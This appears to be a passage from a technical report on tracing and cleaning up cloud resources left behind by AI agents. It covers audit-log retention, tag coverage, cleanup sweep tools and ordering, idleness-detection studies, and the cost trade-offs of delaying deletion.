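Tracing a resource to its creator sometimes requires logs from two systems. Suppose an agent creates a Kubernetes Job on a cluster that adds EC2 instances when it runs out of capacity. CloudTrail shows that the cluster's software requested an instance, but the agent's request is in the Kubernetes audit log. The operator has to find the Pods that needed the instance, follow their owner references to the Job, and search the Kubernetes audit log for the request that created the Job.

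Tracing a disk also takes an extra step. AWS's *Why can't I search CloudTrail event logs to find the username* explains that CloudTrail has no `CreateVolume` record for a disk that EC2 creates while launching an instance, so the operator has to find the instance first and then look up its launch record. If the disk is no longer attached to anything, its link to the instance may appear only in AWS Config, which records changes to resources, and only if the customer had turned it on before the disk was created.

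### How long the records last

CloudTrail's event history covers the last 90 days in each Region, according to AWS's *How do I find out which user launched an EC2 instance*. A long-lived parent resource can therefore keep creating machines after the record of its own creation has dropped out of the history. In the example, the operator investigated on 21 August, 81 days after the agent created the group. By 10 September, 101 days after the group's creation, the history would still include the replacement machine's launch but not the agent's request.

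To avoid this, an organisation can create a trail, which copies CloudTrail's records to storage, where the organisation can keep them for as long as it wants. The agent should not have permission to delete the copies or turn off the trail.

A Kubernetes API server keeps no audit log unless an administrator configures one. Slurm's accounting database keeps job records indefinitely unless the site sets a limit, so it can show who submitted a job months ago. If several runs share a username, the record will not show which run submitted the job unless it also contains a run identifier.

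AWS's *CloudTrail Lake now supports event enrichment and expanded event size* (2025) announced a way to add tags to log records, so that an operator can, for example, search for every deletion by callers with a particular tag. The added tags are available only in data stores that the customer has configured to include them. AWS says they do not appear in the ordinary event history, trails, or the records it sends to EventBridge, which many customers use for alerts.

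### The limits of AWS's createdBy tag

AWS can add a tag called `aws:createdBy`, which contains the user name or session name behind a resource. Customers cannot edit or delete it. This sounds ideal for finding orphans, but AWS designed the tag for dividing up costs, and its limits make it a poor substitute for a run identifier:

- It appears only in the billing console and billing reports, so an operator cannot search for it with AWS's Tag Editor.
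- The organisation's management account has to activate it, and AWS does not add it to resources that already exist.
- It works in 14 Regions, which do not include London.
- AWS adds it on a best-effort basis, so some resources may not get one.
- It covers a fixed list of requests. The list includes launching an instance and creating a stack, but not creating a fleet, an Auto Scaling group or a Lambda function.

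The tag is still a useful backup. If an unfamiliar disk appears on a bill, the tag may be the quickest way to find out who created the disk. It would be less useful for the Auto Scaling group in the example, because AWS does not tag the group and any tag on its machines would probably identify the Auto Scaling service as the creator.

### Creation alerts and billing alerts

An operator can also use an audit log to spot an agent that is still creating resources. InfoQ reports that CloudTrail records a launch within minutes, whereas AWS's budget alerts rely on billing data that can be a day old.

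The difference matters most when an agent is stuck in a loop. Suppose an agent launches five machines at the start of every hour, and each costs $3 an hour. If an operator receives an alert and terminates the first five within 15 minutes, they cost at most $3.75. If nobody intervenes, after 24 hours there are 120 machines, which have cost $4,500 in total and continue to cost $360 an hour.

InfoQ recommends that operators set up alerts for launching instances, calling a language model and creating a CloudFormation stack before they give an agent any credentials. Alerts for creating fleets, Auto Scaling groups and scheduled functions would also be useful. Without them, an operator who limits alerts to requests from the agent's own role would miss the machines a fleet launches, because the fleet uses a different role.

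Billing alerts are still useful because some costs grow without any new resource. A model endpoint that an agent created last month produces no new creation record, but it keeps adding to the bill.

### How many resources have labels

Tag coverage is the share of resources or spending that has the required labels. Few public figures on it exist, and none seems to cover resources that agents created. The closest measurement comes from the Flux study, which found 22 named jobs in 432 runs, but a job name is not necessarily a run identifier, and the study did not require one.

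The UK Ministry of Justice's *Identifying and Managing Untagged AWS Resources* describes how one large operator finds resources without tags, but it doesn't give the share of resources that are tagged. Staff start with a report of spending that has no `business-unit` tag, search for the resources in Tag Editor, and then contact their owners or correct the files used to create them. They have to check services such as Amazon Kendra by hand because Tag Editor does not list them. After adding a tag, they wait two days to see a full day of correctly labelled costs. The ministry last reviewed the procedure in May 2025 and appears not to have completed the review due that November.

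The ministry mainly uses AWS's London Region, where AWS does not add the `createdBy` tag, so the ministry has to rely on its own labels and logs.

An organisation's own figure for tag coverage can be misleading, depending on what it counts. According to AWS's *Evaluating organization-wide compliance*, resources without tags do not appear as noncompliant in AWS's compliance reports. Suppose 600 of an account's 1,000 resources have a correct `Owner` tag, 100 have an invalid one and 300 have no tags. The report would show 100 problems, which suggests 90% compliance, but only 60% have a correct tag. AWS also evaluates compliance across an organisation only every 48 hours, so a machine that runs for ten hours may never be counted.

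The share of spending that is labelled can differ widely from the share of resources that are labelled. An organisation could have labels on 99% of its spending and still have hundreds of unlabelled functions that cost almost nothing, any of which could launch a machine. Neither share measures whether the labels are correct. A machine counts as labelled even if its owner left the organisation a year ago, or if an agent copied the tag from someone else's example.

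### Cleanup in AWS's agent workshop

In an AWS workshop on coding agents, participants ask an agent to create cloud resources and later delete them. The cleanup instructions, *Module 99*, use the tag `Workshop=AgentToolkit` to find storage buckets, EC2 instances and security groups (sets of network rules). For some of the resources that the agent creates outside a CloudFormation stack, the instructions use name prefixes instead. Participants ask the agent to delete every Lambda function whose name begins with `serverless-api` and every database table whose name begins with `serverless-`.

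A name search misses a function if the agent gave it a different name, and it can lead the agent to delete another team's function whose name starts with the same words. For web APIs, the instructions include no name, only a direction to delete any that were created during the workshop.

The tag search can also miss a security group that the agent creates in an earlier exercise. The exercise calls for a particular name, rule and description, but AWS's suggested prompt does not include the tag. Unless the agent or the participant adds it, the cleanup will miss the group. The final check also searches by tag, so it could wrongly report that nothing remains.

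These gaps matter only to people who run the workshop in their own accounts. At AWS events, each participant gets a separate account, and AWS removes everything in it when the session ends. InfoQ similarly recommends a dedicated account for each agent workload. If an account contains the work of only one run, an operator can tell who created everything in it without labels.

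## How cleanup sweeps work and what operators report

A sweep is a program that lists resources, selects those that appear to be orphans, and deletes or reports them. An operator who has just stopped an agent can sweep for everything that run created. Organisations also schedule sweeps that check a whole account for leftovers every hour or day. A scheduled sweep has no specific run to search for, so it relies on signs such as age or low use, which makes mistakes more likely.

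### Sweeping up after one agent

The order of the steps matters, because control planes keep acting on stored requests and their lists can be slightly out of date. Once the agent process has stopped, the operator can work through these steps:

1. **Block new creation.** Revoke the agent's credentials, and deny creation requests from any roles it gave to machines or functions. Otherwise a script that the agent left behind can launch machines as fast as the operator deletes them. The block should still allow deletion.
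2. **Wait a few minutes.** The control plane may have accepted a request just before the block took effect, and the new resource may not be in its lists yet.
3. **List everything from the run.** Search by run identifier and then search the audit log, in every Region and cluster the agent could reach, because either search can miss resources that the other finds. If a search returns an error, repeat it instead of treating it as an empty list.
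4. **Set aside detached work.** Take anything that someone still wants off the list, and save the settings and logs of the rest. Skipping this step can destroy wanted results or the evidence of what the agent did.
5. **Delete schedules and controllers.** These include CronJobs, function triggers, fleets and Auto Scaling groups, which would otherwise replace the machines. In Slurm, cancel the waiting jobs at this point.
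6. **Delete the remaining machines and jobs.** Some controllers leave their machines running when someone deletes them.
7. **Delete leftover parts.** These include disks, fixed internet addresses and security groups. Trying this earlier often fails because a machine is still using the part.
8. **List again.** Repeat from step 3 until nothing new appears.

In this example, an operator skips the second step. At 15:00, the operator stops `run-52` and blocks its credentials. The run had created an Auto Scaling group with four machines, and two seconds before the block it launched a fifth machine outside the group. The operator lists the run's resources immediately, sees only the group and its four machines, and deletes them. A second list at 15:15 includes the fifth machine, which the first round missed, and the operator terminates it. A third list at 15:25 includes a disk that the agent had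 set to outlast that machine. The list at 15:35 is empty.

One empty list is weak evidence that a cleanup is complete if lists can lag. The operator of one AWS test account found that a tag-search service ran tens of seconds behind the services it covered. Waiting for two empty lists several minutes apart is safer, followed by another check the next day in case a schedule that the search missed has created something overnight. If new resources keep appearing, the operator should trace the newest one through the audit log to find what is creating them, then return to the first step.

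A sweep can fail halfway through. The database company Pinecone describes a cleanup program that records which deletions it planned and which it completed, so the next run can continue where the last one stopped. The program can also safely repeat any deletion, including one that may already have succeeded.

Several tools delete resources in a preset order. *aws janitor*, from the software company Rancher, deletes Kubernetes clusters first, then Auto Scaling groups, load balancers, security groups and CloudFormation stacks. Some deletions can still fail because one resource depends on another, and the tool retries them on its next run. If an agent created everything from one template, deleting the stack first is simpler.

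### Scheduled sweeps by age, expiry label or low use

Without scheduled sweeps, orphans can accumulate until other users run short of machines. In *VM Leakage and Orphan Control in Open-Source Clouds*, Dabrowski and Mills used a simulation to show that a simple attack could deliberately create orphans and leave fewer virtual machines for other users.

A scheduled sweep can use several signs that a resource is an orphan, each of which also puts some wanted work at risk.

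| Sign | Orphans it misses | Wanted work at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age | New ones, until they are old enough | Long jobs |
| Expiry label | Those with no label or a distant date | Jobs that overrun |
| Low use | Busy ones | Standby machines and work that is waiting |
| Missing creator | Those with no record of a creator | Detached work |

Age is the easiest sign to check, but it doesn't show whether anyone needs the resource. Cua's *Expire pools and claims automatically* describes an optional age limit that deletes a sandbox "whether or not it is in use". This is acceptable if the user has set the limit well beyond the length of the longest expected task.

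A sweep can combine age with other criteria. Kyma's *Virtual Machines Garbage Collector* removes machines left behind by test jobs that ended before finishing their own cleanup. It selects a machine only if its name, job label and age all match. Each extra condition makes a mistaken deletion less likely but also leaves more orphaned machines running.

Expiry labels let the creator set a different limit for each resource. The Kubernetes tool *kube janitor* reads a lifetime or an expiry date from an object's annotations. It treats a date without a time as midnight UTC at the start of that day, so an owner who writes `2026-10-12` and expects the work to last through 12 October loses that day. The tool also accepts `forever` as a lifetime, so an agent that can write its own annotations could exempt all its work.

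A sweep can also check whether the creator still exists. Red Hat's *Clean up orphaned instances on a schedule* proposes deleting machines whose `parent` tag names an instance that is gone. It would also delete security groups and launch templates that are more than an hour old and that no instance uses. The one-hour limit protects a new security group whose machine has not launched yet. An organisation could use the same method for agents by tagging each machine with its run identifier and checking whether the run is still active, but it would need a separate list of detached work that should be kept.

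### How the sweep tools differ

Many tools mark a resource for deletion some time before deleting it. If the tool notifies the owner, that time is a notice period in which the owner can object.

Netflix's Janitor Monkey was an early cleanup tool. According to Dice's *Netflix Open-Sources ‘Janitor Monkey’ AWS Cleanup Tool* (2013), it had separate rules for instances, disks, snapshots and Auto Scaling groups. It marked disks that had been unattached for 30 days, for instance. It typically emailed the owner two days before deleting a resource, and the owner could exempt the resource through an API. By default it ran at 11:00, except on holidays. Dice says it ran on weekends, but OStatic's *Netflix Keeps Open Sourcing its "Simian Army" of Useful Cloud Tools* (2014) quotes Netflix as saying weekdays, which is more plausible because owners are more likely to be at work then.

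Netflix later built a replacement, Swabbie, which checks a marked resource again just before deleting it and removes the mark if the resource no longer qualifies. Operators can combine rules. In one example, Swabbie marks a server group (an Auto Scaling group on AWS) if it is empty and has been disabled for more than 45 days, or if it has expired. If an agent left behind a group with three running machines, only the expiry rule could match it, because the group isn't empty.

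The Kubernetes project's aws-janitor marks AWS resources on one run and deletes them on a later run if they have outlived a set lifetime. An older version of its code package, *resources* (2019), lists the resource types "in dependency order", so that the tool deletes a resource before the things it depends on. Rancher's separate tool also marks resources on one run and deletes them on the next. It skips anything with a chosen ignore tag, and by default it only prints what it would delete. With either tool, owners get no real notice between runs unless someone tells them about the mark.

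Cloud-nuke, another open-source tool, selects and deletes AWS resources in a single run. Users set a minimum age and can include or exclude resources by name or tag. There is no notice period, so these filters are the main protection for resources that are still needed. The tool is best suited to test accounts where everything is disposable.

Cloud Custodian lets operators write their own rules. Its *Comparisons* criticises Janitor Monkey's rules as too specific to Netflix, and says Custodian reads its policies from a configuration file and stores no state of its own. A policy that gives notice before cleanup therefore has to record the notice somewhere else, such as in a tag on the resource. The operator also has to choose the notice period and the exemptions.

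Capital One treated production and test systems differently, according to slides from a 2019 conference talk published by USENIX, a computing association. In production, Cloud Custodian could fix or delete a rule-breaking resource when it was created, but once the resource was an hour old, the tool could only send a notification. Outside production, it could fix or delete resources at any time. The bank also ran a function that gave a resource a new owner when its current one left the company, so notices would still reach someone.

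### How long an orphan can survive

A sweep can leave an orphan running for days even when it works as designed. For example, a sweep might run at 10:00 every day, mark unclaimed resources that are at least 24 hours old, and give owners 48 hours' notice. If an agent launches a machine at 10:01 on Monday and an operator kills the agent a minute later, Tuesday's sweep skips the machine because it is one minute short of 24 hours old. Wednesday's sweep marks it, and the notice ends at 10:00 on Friday, almost four days after the agent was killed.

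1. At 10:00 on Tuesday the machine is one minute too young, so the sweep skips it.
2. At 10:00 on Wednesday the sweep marks it and notifies the owner.
3. At 10:00 on Friday the sweep deletes it.

The machine runs for almost 96 hours, made up of the 24-hour age threshold, up to 24 hours until the next sweep and the 48-hour notice period. If the agent had launched it at 09:59 on Monday, the sweep would have deleted it on Thursday, after 72 hours. At $3 an hour, 96 hours cost $288 for one machine and $8,640 for 30.

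Small timing differences can add another day. If Wednesday's sweep reaches the machine at 10:04 and Friday's reaches it at 10:01, the 48-hour notice period still has three minutes left, so the machine remains until Saturday. *The Janitor Process*, a guide to the periodic cleanup program in the logging software rsyslog, describes such times as "no earlier than" for this reason. A 47-hour notice period would avoid the problem.

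The delay is longer if the sweep runs only on weekdays. If the agent launches the machine at 10:01 on Thursday, the machine is still too new for the sweep to mark on Friday. The sweep marks it on Monday, and the machine runs until Wednesday, almost six days after its launch.

Sweeping hourly would reduce the 96 hours to about 73. Some teams also delete resources without giving notice first. *e2e-infra-cleanup #15757*, a cleanup workflow for test infrastructure, runs every hour with a default setting of 24 hours. If that setting is an age threshold, an orphan should last no more than about 25 hours.

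### How many orphans a sweep misses

Some orphans survive however long the operator waits, because the sweep never finds them. If an account has 500 orphaned resources, 95% have the right label and 98% are in services and Regions that the sweep lists, the expected number it finds is:

500 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 465.5

It therefore misses about 35. Of the 500, 25 have no label and 10 are in places that the sweep does not list.

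The calculation assumes that resources in unlisted places are just as likely as any others to lack a label. In practice they are probably more likely to, because an unusual service may not support labels and may also be left out of the sweep. The sweep would miss 25 resources if all 10 in unlisted places were also unlabelled and 35 if none were, so the calculation gives a result close to the worst case.

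Tomorrow's sweep will miss the same resources unless someone changes the labels or the sweep's coverage. An operator can find most of the 25 with a separate search for unlabelled resources, then trace them through the audit log. If that search covers only the same services and Regions as the sweep, it will miss resources anywhere else. Some of those can be found in billing records if they cost enough for someone to notice.

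### Detecting abandoned machines from use data

Two studies at IBM tried to identify abandoned virtual machines in the company's private clouds by observing the machines' activity. Neither looked specifically at machines that agents had created.

In *Identifying Resources for Cloud Garbage Collection*, Shen, Young and colleagues tested a tool called Pleco on 51 machines belonging to eight owners. Pleco works like mark-and-sweep garbage collection, with a root that represents users and outside applications. Pleco infers links between machines from logins, network traffic and configuration files, then rates how likely each link is to be in current use.

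Pleco first removes the links it rates as inactive and classifies any machine that users can no longer reach as unproductive with high confidence. It then removes links with low ratings and classifies the machines this cuts off as unproductive with medium confidence. A second model, trained on processor, disk and network use, can raise or lower these ratings.

According to the owners' final answers, 18 of the 51 machines were unproductive. Pleco flagged seven machines with high confidence, and six of them were unproductive. It flagged another 18 with medium confidence, and 12 of those were unproductive. The flags covered all 18 unproductive machines, but also seven that people needed. Deleting only the high-confidence group would have removed a third of the unproductive machines and one that people needed.

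The owners also made mistakes, at first labelling eight unproductive machines as productive and one productive machine as unproductive. They corrected these labels after seeing what was running. Replies to deletion notices may be equally unreliable, so a notice should list what the machine is doing as well as its name.

In *iCSI*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2017) tested a later tool on 750 machines. For four weeks, the tool collected data every four hours on each machine's programs, logins, network connections and resource use. It estimated what each machine was for, then gave more weight to the evidence relevant to that purpose. For example, logins counted more for a programmer's machine than for one that stored backups. The researchers again treated the owners' answers as correct.

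iCSI correctly recognised 90% of the machines in use. It wrongly called 47 of them inactive, compared with 115 for Pleco and 127 for Garbo, another tool, on the same machines. Checking for network connections to active machines had reduced iCSI's errors from 69 to 47. The published rates imply that roughly one in five of the machines it called inactive was in use, and that it left some 90 to 100 inactive machines classed as active. That is accurate enough for sending questions to owners, but not for automatic deletion.

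Kim and colleagues estimate that iCSI could cut costs by 23%. That figure assumes that every owner follows its recommendations.

### Why a busy orphan passes an idleness test

An idleness test measures how hard a machine is working, which Shen and colleagues distinguish from whether anyone wants the result. They point out that backup programs and virus scanners can keep a useless machine busy while an important standby machine does almost nothing.

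Agents can leave orphans that are much busier than these. A training job that nobody wants can keep eight GPUs fully occupied, and a network scan can saturate a connection. Both look like productive work to an idleness test. Network data may not help, because an orphan that contacts thousands of addresses has plenty of connections. iCSI could also reclassify an idle orphan as active if it communicates with a busy one. Pleco handles this better if it can establish that no user or outside application depends on either machine.

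Idleness tests are more useful for a model endpoint that nobody calls, or a worker waiting for instructions from a program that is no longer running. UBARSC's *Introducing the RIOS Reaper for terminating unused AWS resources* (2026) describes a daily sweep for machines and clusters that two image-processing tools can leave running if their main script ends unexpectedly. The sweep looks for the tags that the tools add, then for idle processors or stopped clusters. It only emails the user, because UBARSC considers it safer for a person to delete machines that may still be in use.

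### What operators report

Operators' own figures show how sweeps perform in particular accounts, but nobody has independently checked the results below.

The operator of an AWS account for automated software tests reports an average of about 4,200 deletions a day over 60 days. The daily sweep deletes resources that are at least 12 hours old and have tags marking them as temporary. It finishes within 14 minutes in 99% of cases and spends most of that time looking up the tags of monitoring alarms one by one. The operator reports no wrongful deletions of resources outside the tests. This suggests that the sweep deleted only resources tagged as temporary, but someone may still have wanted some of them. The operator does not report how many orphaned resources the sweep missed.

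Janitor Monkey deleted more than 5,000 resources in a year across Netflix's production and test systems, or about 14 a day. The test account's figure is about 300 times higher, probably because its tests create large numbers of disposable resources, many of which are not machines. The difference isn't evidence that either tool works better.

A report from SAM, an open-source system for running coding agents on cloud machines, describes how two cleanup passes could both miss an unused machine. SAM keeps some machines ready between tasks. When one had waited too long, a timer marked it as stopped in SAM's database and cleared the record of when the wait began. One cleanup pass looked for machines marked as running that had an old wait start time, so it missed this one. The other looked for machines past their maximum lifetime but skipped any marked as stopped. The machine could therefore stay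 at the cloud provider and keep costing money.

The developers added a cleanup pass for stopped machines. It checks that no active work remains, sends the provider a delete request, and marks the machine as deleted in the database only if the deletion succeeds. The report, which a bot wrote from the project's code and discussions, does not include the number of machines the gap affected or their cost.

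The new pass still starts from SAM's database, so it would miss a machine that the provider launched but SAM never recorded. Comparing the provider's list of machines with the database would find it. Any organisation with several sweeps should test them against every possible combination of machine states, because the people who wrote each sweep may have assumed that another would cover the cases it misses.

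### Weighing wrongful deletion against delay

Pinecone considers deleting something still in use far worse than keeping something unused until the next sweep. Its cleanup program therefore checks each candidate again against the latest available data, and waits if that data seems out of date. Deleted data may be irreplaceable, and storing it for another day usually costs little. Waiting can cost more when the resource is an expensive machine, and a misbehaving orphan can do harm in the meantime.

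An operator can roughly calculate whether to give notice before deleting a machine. If the machine costs $3 an hour, 48 hours' notice wastes $144 if nobody wants it. If deleting it would destroy work worth $2,000, giving notice is cheaper on average when the chance that someone wants the machine is above about 7%. This assumes that an owner who wants the machine always objects in time. If only half would, the threshold rises to about 13%, because notice is less likely to save the work.

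Suspending a resource when the notice period starts can remove most of the cost of waiting. If two days of storage cost $2, the threshold in the example falls to about 0.1%, ignoring any harm from interrupting wanted work. Kim and colleagues recommend suspending a machine when iCSI's result is uncertain and terminating it only when all the evidence indicates that it is unused. But suspension can lose a program's unsaved work, and a GPU machine may not restart promptly if someone else has taken the capacity. The operator also has to suspend any fleet or scaling group first.

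Kim and colleagues suggest offering owners a snapshot before termination. A snapshot preserves the disk but not a program's memory, so a training run can resume only from the last progress it saved to disk. The snapshot needs its own owner and expiry date so that it doesn't become another leftover resource.

A **deletion lock** stops the control plane from deleting a resource until someone removes the lock. It protects wanted work even if a sweep's rules are wrong. As with lease extensions, the agent should not be able to set one. Each lock should have a reason and a review date so that it doesn't stay in place after it is no longer needed.

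A sweep can leave uncertain cases to a person. *Cloudsweeper* has a review mode for resources that are too uncertain to delete automatically, by default those more than 30 days old. Kion's *Delete Sandbox Orphaned Resources* offers automatic marking and deletion for test environments but recommends against using them in production.

**Limits on each sweep.** A faulty cleanup rule can match every resource in an account. Capital One's slides recommend limiting a Cloud Custodian policy to 5% of resources or to three resources. This would contain a mistake, but it would also stop the policy from removing 30 machines that an agent had created in a loop. An operator who has confirmed that all 30 came from the same agent run can raise the limit for a single sweep.
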